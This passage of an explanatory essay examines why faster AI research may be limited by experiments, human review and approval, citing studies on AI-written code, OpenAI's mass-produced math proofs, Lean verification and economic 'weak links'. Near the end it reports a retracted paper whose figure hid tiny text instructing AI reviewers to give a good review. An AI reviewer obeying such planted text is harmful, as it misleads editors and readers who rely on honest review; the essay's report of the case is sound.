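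In *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone. But he added that the milestones are defined so broadly that they might take longer to reach. He still doubted the largest speed-ups, because at 2,000 times the old pace even a minor shortage of computing power, data or human expertise would matter.

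Newman was right to concede the point about definitions, but his remaining doubt is strong, because an experiment's running time is not a task that a better researcher can take over. For a 2,000-fold speed-up, all the waiting that remains from a year of research would have to fit into less than four and a half hours, unless researchers also learned far more from each experiment than they do now. Greenblatt's hundredfold gain in usefulness could provide part of that extra learning, but he extrapolates it from differences between people. He thought the forecast's speed-ups were too high, though he also thought its estimates of the human-only times were somewhat too long.

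### What AI companies have seen so far

Anthropic's reports on its own research show big gains in some tasks and a much smaller effect on overall progress. In June 2026, *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had achieved a 52-fold speed-up on one task involving training code. Claude was also writing more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic added to its software. Three months later, in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, the company said it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI.

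These findings are compatible. If writing code took 30 per cent of researchers' time, getting it instantly would make them only 1.4 times faster. The share of code that Claude writes doesn't measure time saved, because people may ask for code they would never have written themselves. AI systems are also well suited to tasks with a clear score, such as making a program run faster, because they can try a change, time it and try again. They don't get such quick feedback when deciding which large experiment should use a month of scarce chips.

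All three results come from Anthropic, which sells Claude, and none of them isolates the effect of speed.

### Whether the speed-up would feed itself

A one-time speed-up of research may also start a process that keeps accelerating, because better AI systems help to build still better ones. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when it would. They define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability. Past gains in efficiency affect the search for new ones directly, usually by using up the easy discoveries. They also lead to more capable models, which help with the search. In a simplified form,

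total feedback = direct effect + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on research)

Each effect is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. If the effects add up to more than 1, progress accelerates even without more people or chips. If they add up to less than 1, progress slows unless the company keeps adding people or chips.

To test this condition, Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. They calculated that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that each point has raised it by about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. At that rate, a ten-point gain multiplies productivity by 2.4, compared with the factor of 4 that the condition requires. They call this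 a rough calculation and see evidence that the 9 per cent figure is rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. They also warn that AI systems might improve quickly at the narrow work of making algorithms more efficient without improving as much at other valuable tasks.

Forethought is more optimistic. It estimates that software efficiency doubles 1.2 times each time the total research effort so far doubles, within a range of 0.4 to 3.6. A value above 1 means that progress accelerates, but at the median values each doubling of efficiency takes only about 3 per cent less time than the one before, so most of the early gain comes from the initial jump. Forethought gives roughly a 60 per cent chance that full automation would compress more than three years of progress at recent rates into one year, and a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten.

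The answer depends heavily on how much experiments contribute to research. Forethought assumes that thought accounts for half of the research input. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, estimate that thought accounts for only a third and experiment compute for the rest. If the supply of computing power stays fixed, a one-third share cuts the returns on research to a third of their original value and puts all the central estimates below 1.

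Chan and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, judge that the feedback could radically accelerate progress, though they call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. They calculate that, once AI does all the research, efficiency gains at the current pace would be enough to expand the automated workforce a hundredfold. In Forethought's formula, that increase would make software progress four times faster.

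All this assumes that AI can take over all of AI research. The researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about whether there is a clear path to that or whether it would take a "quantum leap", as one of them put it.

If people must still do some of the tasks, those tasks limit everything else. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the ceiling as

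maximum research capacity = L × (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

where L is the human workforce, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, here between tasks and below 1. With 90 per cent of tasks automated and an elasticity of 0.5, research capacity can't exceed 100 times what the people could achieve alone. More or faster automated researchers bring a company closer to that ceiling but do not raise it. An AI system able to do 99 per cent of the tasks would raise it to 10,000.

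## Checking, approval and use by people

Finished work usually still needs other people's attention. An engineer checks a change to a program, a manager approves it, and customers decide whether to install it. These steps don't get shorter when a machine does the original work sooner, and they can take longer if the machine also produces more work.

### How a queue forms

Suppose a reviewer can check ten program changes a day and receives eight. If faster tools let the team write twelve a day, the queue grows by two changes a day. After 30 days, 60 changes are waiting, and a new one waits six days for review. The team writes 50 per cent more changes but completes only 25 per cent more, ten a day instead of eight. Writing changes even faster would make the queue grow faster without increasing the number completed.

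Delays start before the reviewer reaches the limit, because work arrives unevenly. In the simplest model from queueing theory, changes arrive at random and take varying amounts of time to check. If the reviewer can check c changes a day and a of them arrive, then

average time from arrival to completed check = 1/(c − a) days

When c is 10, a change takes half a day on average if 8 arrive daily, one day if 9 arrive, and ten days if 9.9 arrive. Raising output from 8 to 9.9 changes a day, an increase of less than a quarter, makes the average delay twenty times as long.

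Academic publishing faces the same problem. Kostakos (2026) points out in *Ignore the Writing* that one author can now generate more plausible-looking manuscripts in a weekend than a conference subcommittee can read in a reviewing cycle.

### Twice the code at one company

Organisations rarely let such a queue grow for long. They can add reviewers, review less carefully or let some work through unreviewed, and one software company did all three. Its chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the product.

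*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI tools, and subtracted the change in output over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed.

Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. AI use probably explains only part of this. The group's main estimate, which removes changes that affected the whole company, is a 1.46-fold increase. Developers' output rose by only about 12 per cent when they first used AI, then kept rising for months as they used AI more.

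Because the company also had more active developers, total pull requests rose to 3.1 times the baseline. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times the baseline, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle on average.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
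| Human approval without a comment | 50% | 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Since the total number of pull requests had tripled, these shares imply that people commented on about 1.7 times as many as before, roughly in line with the growth in reviewers. The number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

Careful review also became slower. Before the increase, nine out of ten pull requests that received a human comment were finished within about 63 hours of work starting. The time for nine out of ten to finish peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. Across all pull requests, the delay came back down, but only because more of them bypassed careful human review.

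The company didn't undo a larger share of its changes, and developers didn't spend disproportionate effort fixing AI-written code. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that such measures miss many defects and don't show whether the code will be hard to maintain. They also regard the company as an unusually favourable case because it didn't limit spending on AI tools.

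### From written code to used software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a much larger study, also looked at the software's potential users. It combined data on the public activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, with records of their AI use. The study matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not, and compared the two groups before and after adoption.

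Developers made 40 per cent more commits (saved sets of changes) with tools that complete lines of code. The cumulative increase reached 140 per cent with interactive agents and 180 per cent with agents that work on their own. But according to MIT Sloan, the developers started only 50 per cent more projects and published only 30 per cent more releases. Across four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps and no increase in total usage.

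They attribute the shrinking gains to the human work between writing code and releasing it, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. In the formula used earlier for AI research, this corresponds to a ρ of −3. If the two inputs had equal weights, even unlimited AI effort would raise output by only 26 per cent. The observed 30 per cent is close to that limit, though the real weights may differ. Developers with AI may also save their work in smaller or less valuable pieces, which would inflate the number of commits and could help explain the gap.

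More human effort could get more apps released, but it would not give people more hours to use them. Someone who is happy with one calendar app has little reason to download a second, however quickly its developer made it.

Both studies measured the effect of AI assistance, not faster hardware, and the tools improved during data collection. But faster chips would mainly speed up the writing, and their benefit would depend on the same later steps.

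### Hundreds of proofs at once

Mathematics has no physical experiments to wait for, so checking accounts for more of the delay. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27 per cent.

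The average result used as much computing as about three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. At that rate, one system working through the 372 results one after another would need about 47 days, and many systems working in parallel would need far less. If two specialists spent two weeks checking each result, they would need about 30 years of combined working time. Major results usually need months or years of expert review, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

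Some of the results also depend on one another. The manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem, which concerns whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, relies on two other new results from the same release, so anyone confirming it must confirm those too. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of publication because a sign error in one had undermined the other two. The company also revised 14 others.

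### What a proof checker can do

About 42 per cent of the main results have a proof that a computer has checked, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). These proofs are written in Lean, a programming language in which people or AI systems can write a proof as a series of very small steps. The software then checks that each step follows from the ones before.

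A proof checker can confirm a proof that has gone unconfirmed for years. In 2013 the mathematician Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the argument eventually filled more than 500 pages and that a formal proof confirmed it only in November 2026. The software can check a formal proof quickly, but for years people had to translate each argument into code, which was slow.

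AI systems can now do much of this translation. In September 2026, a group of Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and by November they could do it in 30 hours. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI's model spent 88 hours on its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion, and another 17 hours formalising and verifying it. This kind of checking is computation, so faster hardware can shorten it as well as the search for the proof.

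People still have to check that the formal statement expresses the original problem. If a translator leaves out a condition, the software may correctly verify a proof of a different theorem. Such an error was easy to rule out for the best-known October result, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers, because its formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition. But when Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in general matched the original problems.

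The written proof may also differ from the one the software checked. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compared the two versions of OpenAI's solution and found that the Lean code often has stronger conditions than the corresponding results in the paper. The formal proof therefore doesn't guarantee that the paper is correct. Anders Hansen, who led the comparison, still thinks the code contains a real solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). But mathematicians who read the paper to learn the method may be studying an argument that nobody has verified.

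A formal proof also does little to help people understand a result. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Until specialists can follow such a proof, they can cite the theorem but can't easily apply the proof's ideas to other problems.

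People have checked the most famous result fastest. By 19 October, less than two weeks after the release, number theorists had worked through much of the proof of the weaker Riemann hypothesis, and some of them had developed techniques that it used. They found that it combined well-known ideas in a surprising way, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Less prominent results may wait much longer to be checked. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that he expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable. He also expects some errors, possibly serious, and worries most about the proofs without a Lean version.

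Newer results have kept arriving in the meantime. On 16 October, OpenAI's models produced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain computations must take. They formalised it the next day, according to Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* (2026). Three specialists will lead the human review, and OpenAI has promised to fund a conference on the result. The company has held back another proof, 1,147 pages long, on the mathematical foundations of particle physics. Five physicists are examining it and want to be convinced it is correct before releasing it.

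### When the checker shares the author's errors

Most work can't be checked with Lean, because no precise rules define a good business plan or a well-designed experiment. A language model can review such work in minutes, and its comments are often useful. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) describes trials of a Google reviewing tool at two computer science conferences. Among authors of theoretical papers, 35.4 per cent found gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Finding such gaps early saves human reviewers time.

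A model may make the same mistakes when it reviews work as when it writes it. Suppose a draft contains 100 errors and each reviewer misses 20. If two reviewers miss errors independently, both will miss only about four. But if the reviewers are copies of one model, and no copy can recognise 15 of those 20 errors, a second copy would catch nearly all of the other five, while the 15 would remain however many copies reviewed the draft. Such errors would be especially likely to survive if the same model also wrote the draft, because it could not notice them while writing.

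*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives some evidence of this overlap. The researchers asked 45 scientists to judge human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9 per cent of the time, compared with 3.4 per cent for two human reviewers. Three AI reviewers together covered 83 per cent of the parts of a paper that a human panel criticised, but made only 46.3 per cent of the panel's specific criticisms.

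The overlap between AI reviewers suggests that each additional one contributes less than an additional person would. It doesn't prove that they miss the same errors, because they may simply be noticing the same real faults. The same study also found a clear benefit from adding AI to a human panel, since 81.8 per cent of the points that only AI reviewers raised were correct.

Authors can also hide instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. Retraction Watch describes a biomechanics paper that was retracted after one of its figures was found to contain tiny type matching the colour of the graph. The type instructed any AI reviewer to give the paper a good review. Lean is much harder to influence this way because it checks proofs by fixed rules, whatever the author claims about them.

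Kostakos expects that AI will eventually write and review most papers. He proposes that reviewers largely ignore the writing, since polished prose no longer shows that an author worked carefully. This would save reviewers some reading, but they would still have to judge whether the method supports the result.

Whether an organisation can automate approval as well depends partly on how serious a mistake would be. The company that He and colleagues studied began approving some program changes automatically, and engineers can usually reverse a bad change. A regulator cannot reverse the harm an unsafe medicine has already done. Approval may also wait for a fixed date. If a committee meets on the first Monday of each month, an application completed the day after a meeting waits at least 27 days, even if a machine prepared it in a minute.

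### Weak links in the economy

In the version of *AI and Our Economic Future* published in summer 2026, the economist Charles Jones makes a similar argument about whole economies. He notes that people now have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times more productive. He attributes this to "weak links", his term for bottleneck tasks that the rest of a process can't make up for.

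A standard formula shows how much the economy would gain if part of its work became free and instant while the rest stayed the same:

output, relative to before = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

Here s is that work's original share of the value of output. As before, σ is the elasticity of substitution, but now it is between different kinds of work and is below 1. When σ is 0.5, the formula gives Amdahl's ceiling, 1/(1 − s).

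| Share of work that becomes free | Output at elasticity 0.5 | Output at elasticity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| 33% | 1.5 | 1.14 |
| 90% | 10 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 100 | 4.6 |

If software made up 2 per cent of the economy, for example, free and instant software would raise output by about 2 per cent. The gain would be larger if the people who used to write software moved to other work. If everyone moved to where they were most useful, the gain would be about 4 per cent at an elasticity of 0.5.

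Most of the benefit comes late, whereas in the 100-day project the first tenfold increase in thinking speed brought most of the gain. Jones concludes that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. He adds that risks may arrive sooner than benefits, because someone trying to do damage needs to break only one link.

Jones and Tonetti apply the idea to US economic history in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). In their model, automation raises growth mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. Machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. In the model, automation accounts for around half of past growth, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026).

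Jones and Tonetti call their forecasts preliminary, and the results depend heavily on the assumptions. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites an estimate from their paper that output will be 4 per cent higher by 2040, and that an explosion in growth may be detectable only after 2100. In the fastest scenario, the economy is growing by 13 per cent a year by 2040, according to *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026). At that rate it would double in less than six years, compared with about 35 years at the 2 per cent a year typical of the past 150 years.

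Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, expecting automation to spread to the remaining work sooner than Jones does. The weak-links model doesn't rule this out, and Jones himself thinks growth could accelerate greatly if AI and advanced robots could perform every task. But the last few per cent of the work may include some of the hardest tasks to automate, such as physical care and decisions for which people want someone to be responsible.
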